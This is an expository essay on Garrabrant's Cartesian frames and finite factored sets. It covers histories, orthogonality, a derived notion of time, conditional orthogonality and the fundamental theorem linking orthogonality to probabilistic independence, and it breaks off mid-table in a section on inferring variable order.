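Alice can respond to Bob's reply with her second move, but the reply isn't observable in this frame. If Bob copies her, his reply depends on her opening, so the column for copying contains both replies. The definition of observability is also too strong here, because it would require a policy that opens one way if Bob will reply with the king's pawn and the other way if he will reply with the queen's pawn.

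The solution is to externalize her opening. The new agent is Alice from that point on, and its environment has four columns, one for each combination of an opening and a reply. She now has sixteen policies, because she chooses a knight or a bishop for each of the four combinations. She has more options than before because, in the original frame, policies that differed only in what to do after an opening she didn't play were duplicates. In the new frame, Bob's reply is observable. Garrabrant therefore calls a partition *observable after time T* if it is observable once we have externalized T, the partition of histories by what has happened so far.

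With eight histories there are 256 properties, including the two trivial ones, and we can count how many fall into each class:

| | controllable | observable |
|---|---|---|
| **before the game** | 162 | 2 |
| **after Alice's opening** | 16 | 16 |
| **after her second move** | 0 | 256 |

After the opening, Alice controls a property only if, for each of the four combinations of opening and reply, exactly one of her two remaining moves makes it true. There are 2⁴ = 16 such properties. She observes the 16 properties that depend only on the opening and the reply. After her second move she has no choices left, so she controls nothing and observes everything.

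The frame after Alice's opening doesn't change when Bob replies. His reply counts as observable as soon as she has opened, because her only remaining choice comes after it. Time in this sense advances only when the agent makes a decision.

Garrabrant proves the general case. When each partition in a sequence is finer than the one before, externalizing each in turn makes every later agent a multiplicative subagent of the earlier ones. A later agent can't control more than an earlier one, because anything one member of a team can guarantee whatever its teammates do, the whole team can guarantee too. It can't observe less, because it chooses a separate policy for each possible past, so it can build a conditional policy for each one. Garrabrant describes time as a kind of ritual in which an agent gives up control over the world in return for being able to condition on it.

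### Why Garrabrant came to think this wasn't enough

In the 2021 paper on finite factored sets, Garrabrant judges that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture a meaningful notion of time. The chess game shows one difficulty. We supplied the order ourselves, with the opening first, but the theorem holds for any sequence of ever finer partitions, including one that begins with Alice's last move. Control would shrink and observation would grow in that order too, so we can't use this pattern to determine which order is correct.

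The frame does contain a clue about time, because externalizing Alice's opening makes Bob's reply observable, while externalizing only her last move doesn't. If Alice has decided only that her last move will be a knight move, whatever happens, her opening is still undecided, and a Bob who copies it could still reply either way. But this clue concerns what one agent can condition on, and it depends on a frame that already separates Alice's policies from Bob's, whereas Garrabrant had hoped to derive time from the structure of the possible worlds.

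He explained this dissatisfaction in his interview with Filan. Cartesian frames start from a function that maps each pair in A × E to a world, and he came to think that this function needed to be derived as well.

His first objection is to starting with a function, which is a special kind of relation that links each input to exactly one output. One could instead start with a relation between choices and worlds and ask when it is a function. His second objection is to making the input a pair. Writing A × E assumes that one can vary the agent's choice while holding the environment fixed, and vice versa. This builds in a system of interventions, and questions about what comes before what depend heavily on which interventions are possible.

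Garrabrant wanted to treat the product like the function, as something that satisfies extra conditions he could state and check. Working out those conditions led him to a combinatorial notion of independence he calls orthogonality, and then to finite factored sets, in which one variable comes before another if the first variable's history is contained in the second's.

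## Finite factored sets: factors, history and time

The theory of finite factored sets starts from a plain set and defines when that set is a product, whereas a Cartesian frame assumes a product.

The board game Quarto shows the idea. It has sixteen pieces, each tall or short, light or dark, round or square, and solid or hollow. Exactly one piece has each combination of height, colour, shape and solidity.

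Garrabrant defines a *factorization* of a set S as a set B of nontrivial partitions of S such that, for every choice of one part from each partition in B, exactly one element of S lies in all the chosen parts. A partition is trivial if it has exactly one part. The partitions in B are called *factors*. A *finite factored set* is a pair F = (S, B), where S is a finite set and B is a factorization of S.

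Trivial partitions don't count as factors, just as 1 doesn't count as a prime factor, because one could add or drop them without changing anything. The "exactly one" condition rules out, for example, factoring the numbers 0 to 4 by whether they are below 2 and whether they are odd. These two partitions single out 0, 1 and 3, but they don't separate 2 from 4.

Garrabrant presents factorizations as the counterpart of partitions, with products in place of disjoint unions:

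| partition of S | factorization of S |
|---|---|
| a set of non-empty subsets | a set of nontrivial partitions |
| each element lies in exactly one part | each choice of one part per factor leaves exactly one element |
| the sizes of the parts add up to the size of S | the numbers of parts in the factors multiply to the size of S |

### Counting factorizations

Consider the four two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. One factorization has a single factor, which puts every string in its own part. Any other must have two factors with two parts each, because 2 × 2 is the only other way to write 4 as a product. The parts of a factor must also be equal in size, since each part contains one element for every combination of parts from the other factors. Only three partitions split the strings into equal halves. They correspond to the first bit, the second bit, and whether the two bits are equal. Any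 two of these work together, so there are four factorizations:

- the partition with every string in its own part
- the first bit and the second bit
- the first bit and whether the bits are equal
- the second bit and whether the bits are equal

A set of prime size has only the first kind. A prime isn't a product of smaller whole numbers, so there is room for only one factor, and that factor must put every element in its own part. For other sizes, the number of factorizations grows quickly:

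| elements | factorizations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 61 |
| 8 | 1,681 |
| 9 | 5,041 |
| 10 | 15,121 |
| 12 | 13,638,241 |

For six elements, there are ten ways to split the set into two groups of three and then six ways to match the members of one group with those of the other. This gives 60 factorizations, and the trivial one makes 61. In general, the number of factorizations of a given form is n!, the number of ways to place n elements in a grid, divided by the number of rearrangements that leave the factorization unchanged. A set of eight has 8!/(4! × 2!) = 840 factorizations of the form 4 × 2. It also has 8!/(2!³ × 3!) = 840 of the form 2 × 2 × 2, where the 3! appears because the order of the three factors doesn't matter. With the trivial factorization, the total is 1,681.

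Most of this variety comes from the labels on the elements. If we ignore the labels, a set has only as many factorizations as there are ways to write its size as a product. MathWorld's *Unordered Factorization* gives three ways for 8 and four for 12.

Garrabrant expected to find the counts in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which mathematicians use to check whether a sequence has already been studied. The Bell numbers, which count the partitions of a set, are entry 110 out of more than 300,000. The counts of factorizations weren't there, even after he tried removing the degenerate cases. Garrabrant (2021), in *The number of factorizations of an n-element set*, added them as sequence A338681 on April 30. Their absence suggests that few people had thought about factorizations in this form, though it doesn't show that the concept is useful. The size of the counts matters more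 for the theory, because a set of only twelve elements has over thirteen million factorizations, and each determines its own ordering of which variables come first.

### Chimeras and histories

A factorization lets us combine two elements into a third. Take the tall, dark, round, hollow Quarto piece and the short, light, square, solid one. If we keep the height and colour of the first and take the rest from the second, we get the tall, dark, square, solid piece, which must exist and must be unique. Garrabrant calls the function that does this the *chimera function*, after the mythical animal made of parts of other animals. For a set C of factors and elements s and t,

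$$\chi_C(s,t)$$

is the element that agrees with s on every factor in C and with t on every other factor. (Garrabrant later uses the same operation to define counterfactuals.)

We can now say when some of the factors are enough to determine a variable. A set C of factors *generates* a partition X if, for all s and t in S,

$$\chi_C(s,t) \sim_X s,$$

where ∼ with the subscript X means "lies in the same part of X as". In other words, we can replace all of the factors outside C with those of any other element, and the value of X never changes. This is equivalent to saying that anyone who knows the values of the factors in C can work out the value of X.

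The *history* of X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that generates X, meaning that it is a subset of every other set that generates X. It isn't obvious that such a set exists, because two different sets of factors could conceivably each determine X without having a common subset that does.

To rule this out, suppose C and D both generate X. The chimera function satisfies

$$\chi_{C \cap D}(s,t) = \chi_C(\chi_D(s,t),\, t),$$

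because the right-hand side takes a factor from s only if it is in both C and D, and otherwise takes it from t. Since C generates X, the right-hand side lies in the same part of X as χ_D(s, t). Since D generates X, that element lies in the same part as s. So C ∩ D generates X too. The full set B generates every partition, and there are only finitely many sets of factors, so we can intersect all those that generate X. The result still generates X and is a subset of all the others.

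This proof needs B to be a factorization. Suppose we listed the first bit, the second bit and whether they are equal as three basic variables of a two-bit string. We could work out the second bit either from itself or from the other two variables. These two sets have nothing in common, so there would be no smallest set that determines the second bit, and it would have no history. The same problem arises when we learn something that makes the factors depend on each other, so history under conditioning needs an extra requirement.

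The definition implies that the history of a factor contains only that factor and that the history of the trivial partition is empty. It also implies that if Y determines X, then h(X) is a subset of h(Y), and that the history of the common refinement of two partitions is the union of their histories.

### Orthogonality and "before"

Two partitions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common:

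$$X \perp Y \iff h(X) \cap h(Y) = \varnothing$$

X is *before* Y if the history of X is contained in the history of Y, and *strictly before* Y if Y's history also has at least one further factor:

$$X \leq Y \iff h(X) \subseteq h(Y), \qquad X < Y \iff h(X) \subsetneq h(Y)$$

Take the two-bit strings again, with "first bit" and "bits are equal" as the factors. One can think of the first bit as a message sent over an unreliable line, the second as the message received, and equality as the absence of an error. The set has seven partitions with two parts:

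| partition | history |
|---|---|
| **first bit** | first bit |
| **bits are equal** | bits are equal |
| **second bit** | both factors |
| **is the string 00?** | both factors |
| **is the string 01?** | both factors |
| **is the string 10?** | both factors |
| **is the string 11?** | both factors |

The second bit depends on both factors because changing either one alone flips it. Each of the last four questions also depends on both, because changing either factor of a string produces a different string. So the first bit and equality are orthogonal, and both are strictly before the second bit. This fits the message story, where what arrives depends on what somebody sent and whether the line worked.

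Two different variables can have the same history, as the second bit and "is the string 00?" do. Each is then before the other, but neither is strictly before the other. If we had chosen the first and second bits as the factors instead, the second bit would be before equality rather than after it.

### Defining "before" without histories

Garrabrant proves that orthogonality alone is enough to define the order. X is before Y exactly when every partition orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X:

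$$X \leq Y \iff \text{for every partition } Z,\; Y \perp Z \text{ implies } X \perp Z$$

If h(X) is a subset of h(Y), then any history disjoint from h(Y) is also disjoint from h(X). Conversely, suppose h(X) is not a subset of h(Y). Then some factor b is in h(X) but not in h(Y). The history of b is {b}, so b is orthogonal to Y but not to X.

In the message example, the absence of an error is orthogonal to the first bit but not to the second, so the second bit is not before the first. Only the trivial partition is orthogonal to the second bit, and it is orthogonal to everything, so the first bit is before the second.

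Garrabrant thinks this way of defining time makes sense even outside the theory of factored sets. If Z is orthogonal to Y, then Z is useless for learning about Y. So "X is before Y" means that whatever is useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. The definition requires a supply of variables to serve as Z, but no clocks, arrows or interventions. The proof works because every factor is one of the partitions that Z ranges over. If Z were limited to a short list of variables chosen in advance, the factor that distinguishes X from Y might be missing.

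### The Game of Life

The main example in Garrabrant's talk *Finite Factored Sets* is the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid whose cells are alive or dead. Whether a cell is alive at the next step depends only on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. Let S be the set of all runs that start from a square board with 2n + 1 cells on each side. The starting board determines everything that follows, so there is one run for each starting board, or

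$$|S| = 2^{(2n+1)^2}$$

runs in all. Garrabrant takes as factors the questions of whether each cell was alive at the start. To avoid special rules for the edges, he considers only those later cells whose state the starting board determines, so the board loses a row or column on each side at every step.

After one step, a cell's history is the 3 × 3 block of starting cells around it. After two steps it is a 5 × 5 block, and after t steps it is a block with 2t + 1 cells on each side. Garrabrant built small patterns in the game to check that each of these starting cells can make a difference. Here are three cells in the middle row:

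| cell | column | step | starting columns in its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| **Q** | 1 | 2 | −1 to 3 |
| **R** | 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 |

P is strictly before Q because P's block lies inside Q's. P and R are orthogonal because their blocks don't overlap. Q and R are not orthogonal, since both depend on columns 2 and 3. Neither is before the other, even though R's step comes before Q's. The slides for *Finite Factored Sets* give the general rule. One cell is strictly before another if it belongs to an earlier step and the distance between them, in both rows and columns, is at most the number of steps between them. Two cells are orthogonal if the distance between them, in either rows or columns, is greater than the sum of their step numbers.

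Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones in physics, the regions of spacetime from which a signal could have reached a given event. If one event can influence another, the first event's past light cone lies inside the second's. In the Game of Life, influence travels at most one cell per step, and the order derived from histories is consistent with this speed limit.

The agreement holds for single cells but not for the whole board. At every step, the history of the whole board's state contains every starting cell, so the board at step 1 and the board at step 5 are each before the other. The middle cell's state at step 1 depends on only nine starting cells, so if the board is larger than 3 × 3, the whole starting board comes strictly after that state, even though it is earlier in clock time.

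### Whether the order deserves the name "time"

Garrabrant wanted to rescue the concept of time from the strange causal loops that arise in decision theory. He describes years of work on this in MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), the preamble to the theory, where his shortest description of time is that it is causality. In the talk, he uses "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably.

The order agrees with ancestry in an ordinary causal graph. In comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained this by giving each variable in the graph its own independent source of noise. Each variable is then a function of its direct causes and its noise, and the noise terms can serve as the factors. In Pearl's example of the wet pavement, the history of rain consists of the noise for the season and for rain, and the history of the sprinkler consists of the noise for the season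 and for the sprinkler. The season is before both. Rain and the sprinkler are not orthogonal, because their histories share the season's noise, but neither is before the other. The pavement's wetness is after both. As long as every variable's noise makes a difference, one variable is strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of it.

The trouble starts when a variable has no noise of its own. A reader who posts as cousin_it imagined envelopes with numbers inside and three ways in which Alice could come to know the contents of three of them while Bob knows the contents of ten, including those three:

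- Alice and Bob look in the envelopes separately.
- Alice looks in three and tells Bob, who then looks in seven more.
- Bob looks in ten and tells Alice what was in three of them.

In every case, Alice's history contains three envelopes and Bob's contains those three and seven more, so Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's. But in the third case, Bob told Alice what she knows. The relation looked to cousin_it less like causation than like depending on fewer basic facts.

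Christiano agreed that "causal" wasn't quite the right word, but he defended the order. If Alice could misread an envelope, what she perceived would no longer be the same variable as what was in it. If she can't misread it in any possible world, nobody can change what she perceives without changing the contents, and the contents of three envelopes seem to come before the contents of ten. Garrabrant endorsed this view, at least provisionally, and thought it pointed to the largest disagreement between his theory of time and Pearl's.

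Adding errors does separate the three stories, if each act of looking or telling can go wrong in its own way. If Alice and Bob look separately, each has their own source of error, so neither one's knowledge is before the other's. If Alice tells Bob, his history includes her sources of error, and her knowledge is before his. If Bob tells Alice, his knowledge of the three envelopes is before hers, but his knowledge of all ten is not, because she never learns about the other seven. So the order can match the direction of the conversation, but only if people can make errors and we compare the right variables.

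In a second example from cousin_it, Alice looks in three envelopes and reports their contents to Bob, who looks in seven more. She also looks in a special envelope and tells nobody about it. Her knowledge is not before Bob's, because its history includes the special envelope. If she later forgets what was in that envelope, her remaining knowledge is before Bob's, as if forgetting had sent her back in time, even though the special envelope never affected anything she told him.

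Garrabrant partly agreed and said this was one reason he spoke of time rather than causality. That is a retreat from the preamble, where he had explained time as causality. He replied to the example by saying that Alice's knowledge before forgetting and her knowledge afterward are two different variables. Given his non-realism about variables, no continuing thing called "Alice's knowledge" moves through the order. He accepted that the order among such coarse variables can disagree with physical time. This makes his position consistent, but people normally expect an event's date not to depend on how much detail its description includes, and his position gives that up.

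Another problem is that the order of events depends on the choice of factors. When cousin_it asked whether some other factorization of the Game of Life would put a later step before an earlier one, Garrabrant replied that there are an "obnoxious number" of factorizations, each with its own order. The problem is worse if the rules are reversible, as the laws of classical physics are, because the final state then determines the initial one, and the factors could just as well come from the final state.

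Garrabrant answered with a reversible system of two cells. At each step the first cell stays the same, and the second becomes alive if the two cells differed and dead if they matched. Suppose the cells start out independent and the second is alive with probability q. After one step, the second cell is alive with probability q if the first is dead, and with probability 1 − q if the first is alive. If both states of the first cell are possible, the cells are still independent only when q is 1/2. For any other value, the probabilities break the symmetry by favouring the starting cells as the factors over the cells at step 1. How far one can infer an order from probabilities in general is a separate question.

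The same system also shows that the theory's time order can reverse clock order. The second cell always returns to its original state after two steps. Its states at the start and at step 2 therefore carry the same information, and the theory treats them as one variable. If the factors are the cells' starting states, the second cell's state at step 2 comes strictly before its state at step 1.

Garrabrant also compares history with entropy, which measures how much randomness goes into a variable, whereas history lists which randomness does. On this analogy, later variables have more entropy. But in a reversible system the entropy of the complete state stays constant, and so does its history. As cousin_it pointed out, physicists usually get a direction of time by starting from a very improbable large-scale state, and the theory has no such starting point. Garrabrant replied that individual cells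 serve as large-scale descriptions, since they leave out most of the board and their histories do grow.

When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y, Garrabrant wrote, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He suggested that reasonable ways of finding out Y tend to involve finding out enough to determine X, so someone who knows only one of the two is more likely to know X. In the message example, someone might learn what arrived (Y) by learning what somebody sent (X) and whether the line made an error. But they could also read the message at the other end and know Y without knowing X.

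## Conditional orthogonality and its match with independence

Orthogonality as defined so far does not condition on any information. But most causal inference from statistics relies on conditional independence, so the theory also needs a conditional version of orthogonality.

### Two coins that match

Two coin tosses have the outcome set S = {HH, HT, TH, TT}, which we can factor into the first coin and the second coin. Each coin's history contains only itself, so the coins are orthogonal. If we then learn that they landed the same way, we are left with the subset E = {HH, TT}, in which each coin determines the other.

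Under the old definition of history, the first coin has no history within E, because we can work out how it landed from either coin alone, so there is no unique smallest set of factors that determines it. We could say that each coin's history is still just that coin, but then the coins would count as orthogonal even though they are perfectly correlated.

The chimera function combines some factors of one element with the remaining factors of another. If we take the first coin from HH and the second from TT, we get HT, which is not in E. So given that the coins match, we can't vary one while holding the other fixed.

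Garrabrant therefore adds a requirement. A set C of factors *generates* X given E if

$$\chi_C(s,t) \in E \quad \text{and} \quad \chi_C(s,t) \sim_X s \qquad \text{for all } s, t \in E.$$

The first condition, which is new, requires that combining the C-values of any element of E with the remaining values of any other element of E always gives an element of E. This means that learning E must not make the factors in C depend on those outside C. The second condition is the old requirement that the factors in C determine X, now restricted to E.

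The *conditional history* of X given E, written h(X | E), is the smallest set of factors that generates X given E. If X is the first coin, neither coin alone generates it, because combining HH with TT gives an outcome outside E. The empty set meets the first condition but doesn't determine the first coin. Only the set of both coins works, so each coin's history grows to include the other coin.

The new requirement also guarantees that a smallest set exists. The earlier proof showed that if C and D both generate X, then so does C ∩ D, by applying the conditions for C to χ_D(s, t). These conditions now cover only elements of E, and the first condition for D ensures that χ_D(s, t) is in E. Without that first condition, χ_D(s, t) could be an element like HT, which the conditions for C don't cover.

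When we condition on E, adding factors to a set that generates X can stop it from generating X. Suppose there are three coins, E is the event that the first two match, and X is the result of the third. The third coin alone generates X. The first and third together don't, because that set includes the first coin without the second. All three coins do generate X. Garrabrant proves that, for any non-empty E, the factors divide into blocks that have to stay together, which here are {first, second} and {third}. The conditional history of X given E is the union of the blocks needed to determine X within E.

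### Why the extra condition is the right one

The first condition amounts to E being a product of two sets, one of values for the factors in C and one of values for the rest. Mayer (2024) connects this to probability in *A Theory of Structural Independence*. Suppose the factors in C are independent of the others given E, and every element of S has positive probability. Then any values the factors in C can take within E can occur there together with any values the others can take within E, so E is a product. Conversely, if E is a product and the factors were independent to begin with, the factors in C remain independent of the others given E.

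It isn't enough that all values of two variables remain compatible. Suppose we toss three coins and learn that the number of heads is even:

$$E = \{HHT,\; HTH,\; THH,\; TTT\}$$

All four combinations of the first two coins are still possible. But changing any one coin makes the number of heads odd, so all three coins form a single block and each has all three in its history. The first two coins are therefore not orthogonal given E. If the third coin is fair, they are still independent given E. If the third coin lands heads 90% of the time and the first two are fair, the first two differ in 90% of the cases with an even number of heads, so they are not independent given E.

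### Orthogonality given a variable

X and Y are *orthogonal given E* if their conditional histories have no factor in common. They are orthogonal given a variable Z if this holds for every part of Z:

$$X \perp Y \mid Z \iff h(X \mid z) \cap h(Y \mid z) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

This is *conditional orthogonality*, which factored space models call structural independence given Z.

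Learning something can also shrink a history. Take the children whose foot size and reading ability both depend on their age. Let the factors be age, the other influences on foot size, and the other influences on reading. The histories of both traits contain age, so the traits are not orthogonal. Given a child's exact age, each history contains only the other influences on that trait, so the traits become orthogonal.

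A history can also differ from one part of Z to another. Suppose two dice determine the amounts in two envelopes, and a coin toss determines whether Ann gets the first envelope and Bob the second, or the reverse. Each person's amount has the coin and both dice in its history. Given heads, the history of Ann's amount contains only the first die, and the history of Bob's contains only the second. Given tails, Ann's contains only the second die and Bob's only the first. The histories are disjoint in both cases, so the amounts are orthogonal given the coin, even though no single assignment of dice to people works for both cases.

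Garrabrant shows that X is orthogonal to itself given Z exactly when Z determines X, because that is the only case in which X's history is empty in every part of Z.

### Five rules

Conditional orthogonality satisfies five rules. In each rule, "Y and W together" means the common refinement of Y and W, and everything is conditional on the same Z.

- Symmetry: if X is orthogonal to Y, then Y is orthogonal to X.
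- Decomposition: if X is orthogonal to Y and W together, then it is orthogonal to each of them.
- Weak union: if X is orthogonal to Y and W together, then it is still orthogonal to Y once we also learn W.
- Contraction: if X is orthogonal to Y, and is orthogonal to W once we also learn Y, then it is orthogonal to Y and W together.
- Composition: if X is orthogonal to Y and also to W, then it is orthogonal to Y and W together.

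The first four are essentially the *semigraphoid axioms*, which conditional independence satisfies in every probability distribution. A relation that also satisfies composition is a *compositional semigraphoid*. (d-separation obeys all five and a sixth, intersection, which causes trouble when variables determine one another.)

Symmetry follows directly from the definition. Decomposition and composition hold because the history of Y and W together is the union of their separate histories, and a set is disjoint from a union of two sets exactly when it is disjoint from both.

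The other two rules depend on a less obvious fact. If X and Y are orthogonal given z, then also learning the value of Y doesn't change the history of X. To prove contraction, Garrabrant first shows that the history of Y and W together consists of Y's history and the histories that W has once we know each value y of Y:

$$h(Y \text{ and } W \mid z) = h(Y \mid z) \,\cup \bigcup_{y \in Y} h(W \mid y \cap z)$$

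By the first assumption, h(X | z) is disjoint from h(Y | z). It equals h(X | y ∩ z), so by the second assumption it is also disjoint from each h(W | y ∩ z).

### A message and its key

Probabilistic independence violates composition, as Garrabrant and colleagues show with an example from encryption. The message is a string of bits, and the key is a string of the same length, generated by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The encrypted message is the XOR of the two, which is 1 where the message and the key differ and 0 where they agree.

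The key alone reveals nothing about the message, and neither does the encrypted text alone, because each of its bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is. Together they reveal the whole message, so the message is independent of each one separately but not of the pair.

If the factors are the message and the key, the message is orthogonal to the key. It is not orthogonal to the encrypted text, whose history contains both factors, so composition doesn't apply. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, whereas they are orthogonal if no source of randomness influences both. The encrypted text gives no information about the message, so the two are independent even though the message factor influences both.

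This lack of shared information depends on the exact probabilities. Suppose each bit of the key is 1 with probability 51%. An encrypted bit is then 1 with probability 51% if the message bit is 0, and with probability 49% if the message bit is 1, so the encrypted text carries a little information about the message. But the message and the key stay independent however biased the key is.

Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point with two fair coins, but they bias the wrong coin. They state that making the first coin slightly unfair stops it from being independent of the XOR of both coins. In fact, it stays independent as long as the second coin, which plays the role of the key, is fair.

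### The fundamental theorem

The theorem connecting the two notions concerns all probability distributions that make the factors independent. In such a distribution, the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of its parts, one from each factor. For the coins, these are the distributions we get by choosing a bias for each coin and tossing the coins separately.

The *fundamental theorem of finite factored sets* states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every one of these distributions. Here independence means that

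$$P(x \cap z)\,P(y \cap z) = P(x \cap y \cap z)\,P(z)$$

for all parts x, y and z of the three variables. This is the usual definition of conditional independence multiplied through by P(z)², so that it still makes sense when z has probability zero.

Two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent whatever the biases of the factors. The theorem is the counterpart of Verma and Pearl's result about d-separation, but it covers every partition of S, not just the variables drawn in a graph.

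The theorem also gives the time order a meaning in terms of probability. Orthogonality alone is enough to define that order, so we can replace "orthogonal" in the definition with "independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent".

### The proof by polynomials

Garrabrant's proof represents each subset of S by a *characteristic polynomial*. For the coins, let h₁ and t₁ stand for heads and tails on the first coin, and h₂ and t₂ for heads and tails on the second. Each element becomes a product, such as h₁t₂ for HT, and a subset's polynomial is the sum of the products for its elements. Replacing the letters with their probabilities gives the probability of the subset.

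| subset | polynomial | factored form |
|---|---|---|
| **all four outcomes** | h₁h₂ + h₁t₂ + t₁h₂ + t₁t₂ | (h₁ + t₁)(h₂ + t₂) |
| **first coin heads** | h₁h₂ + h₁t₂ | h₁(h₂ + t₂) |
| **both equal** | h₁h₂ + t₁t₂ | does not factor |

The polynomial for "first coin heads" splits into one polynomial for each coin because the event restricts only the first coin. The polynomial for "both equal" can't be split because the values allowed for one coin depend on the other. In general, the irreducible factors of a subset's polynomial correspond exactly to the blocks of entangled factors described earlier.

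The central lemma is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when

$$Q_{x \cap z} \cdot Q_{y \cap z} = Q_{x \cap y \cap z} \cdot Q_z$$

for all x, y and z, where Q is the characteristic polynomial. This is the equation for independence with polynomials in place of probabilities. We can test it on the coins. Let x be "first coin heads", y "second coin tails" and z "both equal". The left side is h₁h₂ · t₁t₂. The right side is zero, because no outcome meets all three descriptions. The coins are therefore not orthogonal given that they match.

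Suppose first that X and Y are orthogonal given z. Let C be the history of X given z, and R the set of all other factors. Each of the four polynomials is then a product of a part for C and a part for R. Restricting to x changes only the C part, and restricting to y changes only the R part. Both sides of the equation are therefore products of the same four pieces, the C part with and without x and the R part with and without y, so they are equal. Substituting probabilities for the letters gives independence.

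For the converse, suppose X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent. The two sides of the equation are then equal whenever the letters stand for probabilities. They are also equal for any positive numbers, since we can rescale the numbers for each factor to sum to one, and this changes both sides in the same proportion. Polynomials that agree on all positive inputs are identical, so the two sides are the same polynomial. Therefore, Q_z divides the left side for all x and y.

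Suppose the histories of X and Y given z shared a factor b. The polynomial p of the block containing b is an irreducible factor of Q_z. Like a prime number, an irreducible polynomial that divides a product must divide one of its terms. So for any x and y, p divides either the polynomial of x ∩ z or that of y ∩ z. It must then divide the polynomial of x ∩ z for every x, or that of y ∩ z for every y, since otherwise we could pick an x and a y for which it divides neither.

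Suppose it divides the polynomial of x ∩ z for every x. Then, given z, learning the value of X places no further restriction on the factors in the block. We can determine X without them, so b is not in X's history after all. The same argument applies to Y in the other case. So the histories have no factor in common.

### The proof by relevant factors

Garrabrant and colleagues give a second proof, which they credit to Mayer and consider more elegant. It is based on which factors can affect the probability of an event. A factor is *relevant* to an event A given E if changing only that factor's distribution can change P(A | E), and *irrelevant* otherwise.

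If we know that the two coins match, the probability that the first landed heads is

$$\frac{h_1h_2}{h_1h_2 + t_1t_2}.$$

If the first coin is fair, this equals h₂. Replacing a fair second coin with one that lands heads 80% of the time raises the probability from 50% to 80%, even though the first coin is unchanged. The second coin is therefore relevant to the first given that they match.

The proof has two halves. The first shows that if A and B are independent given E in every distribution that makes the factors independent, then no factor is relevant to both. Take two such distributions, P and Q, that differ in only one factor. Their average also makes the factors independent, because all the other factors have the same distribution in both. If we write out the independence of A and B for P, for Q and for their average, most terms cancel, leaving

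$$\bigl(P(A \mid E) - Q(A \mid E)\bigr)\bigl(P(B \mid E) - Q(B \mid E)\bigr) = 0.$$

So no single change to the factor can affect the probabilities of both A and B.

We still have to rule out that one change to a factor affects A and a different change to the same factor affects B. If a change affects A, so does every sufficiently similar change, and none of these can affect B. Along a path from these changes to any other change of the factor, the effect on B is zero exactly when a certain polynomial is zero. This polynomial is zero at infinitely many points near the start of the path, so it is zero everywhere on it. The factor is therefore irrelevant to B.

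The second half shows that, given E, the factors relevant to A are exactly those in its history. A factor outside the history cancels out of P(A | E), so it is irrelevant. The harder step is to show that E constrains the relevant and irrelevant factors separately. Let B be the event that the irrelevant factors take certain values. Making B certain changes only the distributions of irrelevant factors, so it leaves the probability of A unchanged, and A and B are independent given E. By the first half, the factors relevant to A are irrelevant to B, so B is also independent of their values given E. The two groups of factors are therefore independent given E, which means that E is the product of a set of values for one group and a set of values for the other.

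This proof shows that the history of a variable given E is the set of factors whose biases can affect the variable's probabilities once we know E, which is a plainer description than the definition.

### Independence without structure

We don't have to check every distribution to establish orthogonality. Garrabrant and colleagues prove *strong completeness*: if X and Y are independent given Z throughout some non-empty open set of the distributions that make the factors independent, then they are orthogonal given Z. An open set contains, along with each distribution, all those sufficiently close to it. Independence throughout such a set extends to all the other distributions, again because a polynomial with infinitely many zeros along a line is zero on the whole line.

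For two coins, we can picture the distributions as points in a square, with the first coin's chance of heads on one axis and the second coin's on the other. The first coin is independent of whether the coins match only if the second coin is fair or the first always lands the same way. These cases make up two opposite edges of the square and a line through its middle. They contain no open set, so the theorem correctly implies that the two variables are not orthogonal.

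But someone with data usually has only one distribution, a single point in the square, and doesn't know the factors. The theorem still implies that variables that are dependent in that distribution can't be orthogonal in any factored set that fits it, but independent variables may or may not be orthogonal.

Sometimes no factored set can account for all the independences in a distribution. If the four two-bit strings are equally likely, then any two of these three variables are independent: the first bit, the second bit, and whether the bits are equal. Suppose some factorization made all three pairs orthogonal. By composition, the first bit would be orthogonal to the other two variables together. But those two determine the first bit, so it would be orthogonal to itself, which is true only of a trivial partition.

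Such cases can arise for a reason, even though a bias picked at random from a continuous range has no chance of being exactly 1/2. People make encryption keys fair on purpose, and coins are nearly fair because they are nearly symmetrical. Garrabrant also expects the problem to arise in logical induction, a method he helped develop for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He thinks four equally likely possibilities will often turn up there, at least approximately, and he considers the theory's lack of a reasonable way to represent them a major obstacle.

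## Inferring which variable comes first

The order among variables depends on the factors, but someone who records what happens has only a set of outcomes and an estimate of how likely each one is. Garrabrant therefore considers every factored set that could underlie the outcomes, and accepts an order only if it holds in all of them.

### Models and databases

Let Ω be the set of outcomes we can tell apart. Looking only for factorizations of Ω would be too restrictive, because the outcomes may leave out part of what produced them. For example, a set of seven outcomes has only the trivial factorization, no matter how many coin tosses produced them.

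A *factored set model* of Ω consists of a finite factored set F = (S, B) and a function f that assigns an outcome in Ω to every element of S. Each element of S fully describes what happened, and f gives the outcome we would see. Several elements can lead to the same outcome. A partition X of Ω gives a partition of S, which groups the elements of S by the part of X that f sends them to. We write H_X for the history of this partition of S.

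An *orthogonality database* D consists of two lists of triples (X, Y, Z) of partitions of Ω. For each triple in the first list, O, X must be orthogonal to Y given Z. For each triple in the second list, N, it must not be. If Z is the trivial partition, the rule concerns plain orthogonality. A model fits D if it obeys every rule, and D is *consistent* if at least one model fits it. The order that follows from D is

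$$X <_D Y \iff H_X \subsetneq H_Y \text{ in every model that fits } D.$$

Additional rules can only exclude models, so an order that follows from a few rules still follows from a longer list.

The rules can come from probabilities. By the fundamental theorem, each dependence in the data gives a rule for N. An independence gives a rule for O only if we assume it isn't a coincidence.

Every inferred order between nontrivial variables relies on that assumption. Any distribution has a model with a single factor, whose value determines the outcome. In this model, all nontrivial variables have the same history, so none is strictly before another. The model also satisfies every rule in N that comes from real dependences, so only a rule in O can exclude it.

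### Two bits

Suppose we record two bits many times and find these probabilities:

| | second bit 0 | second bit 1 | total |
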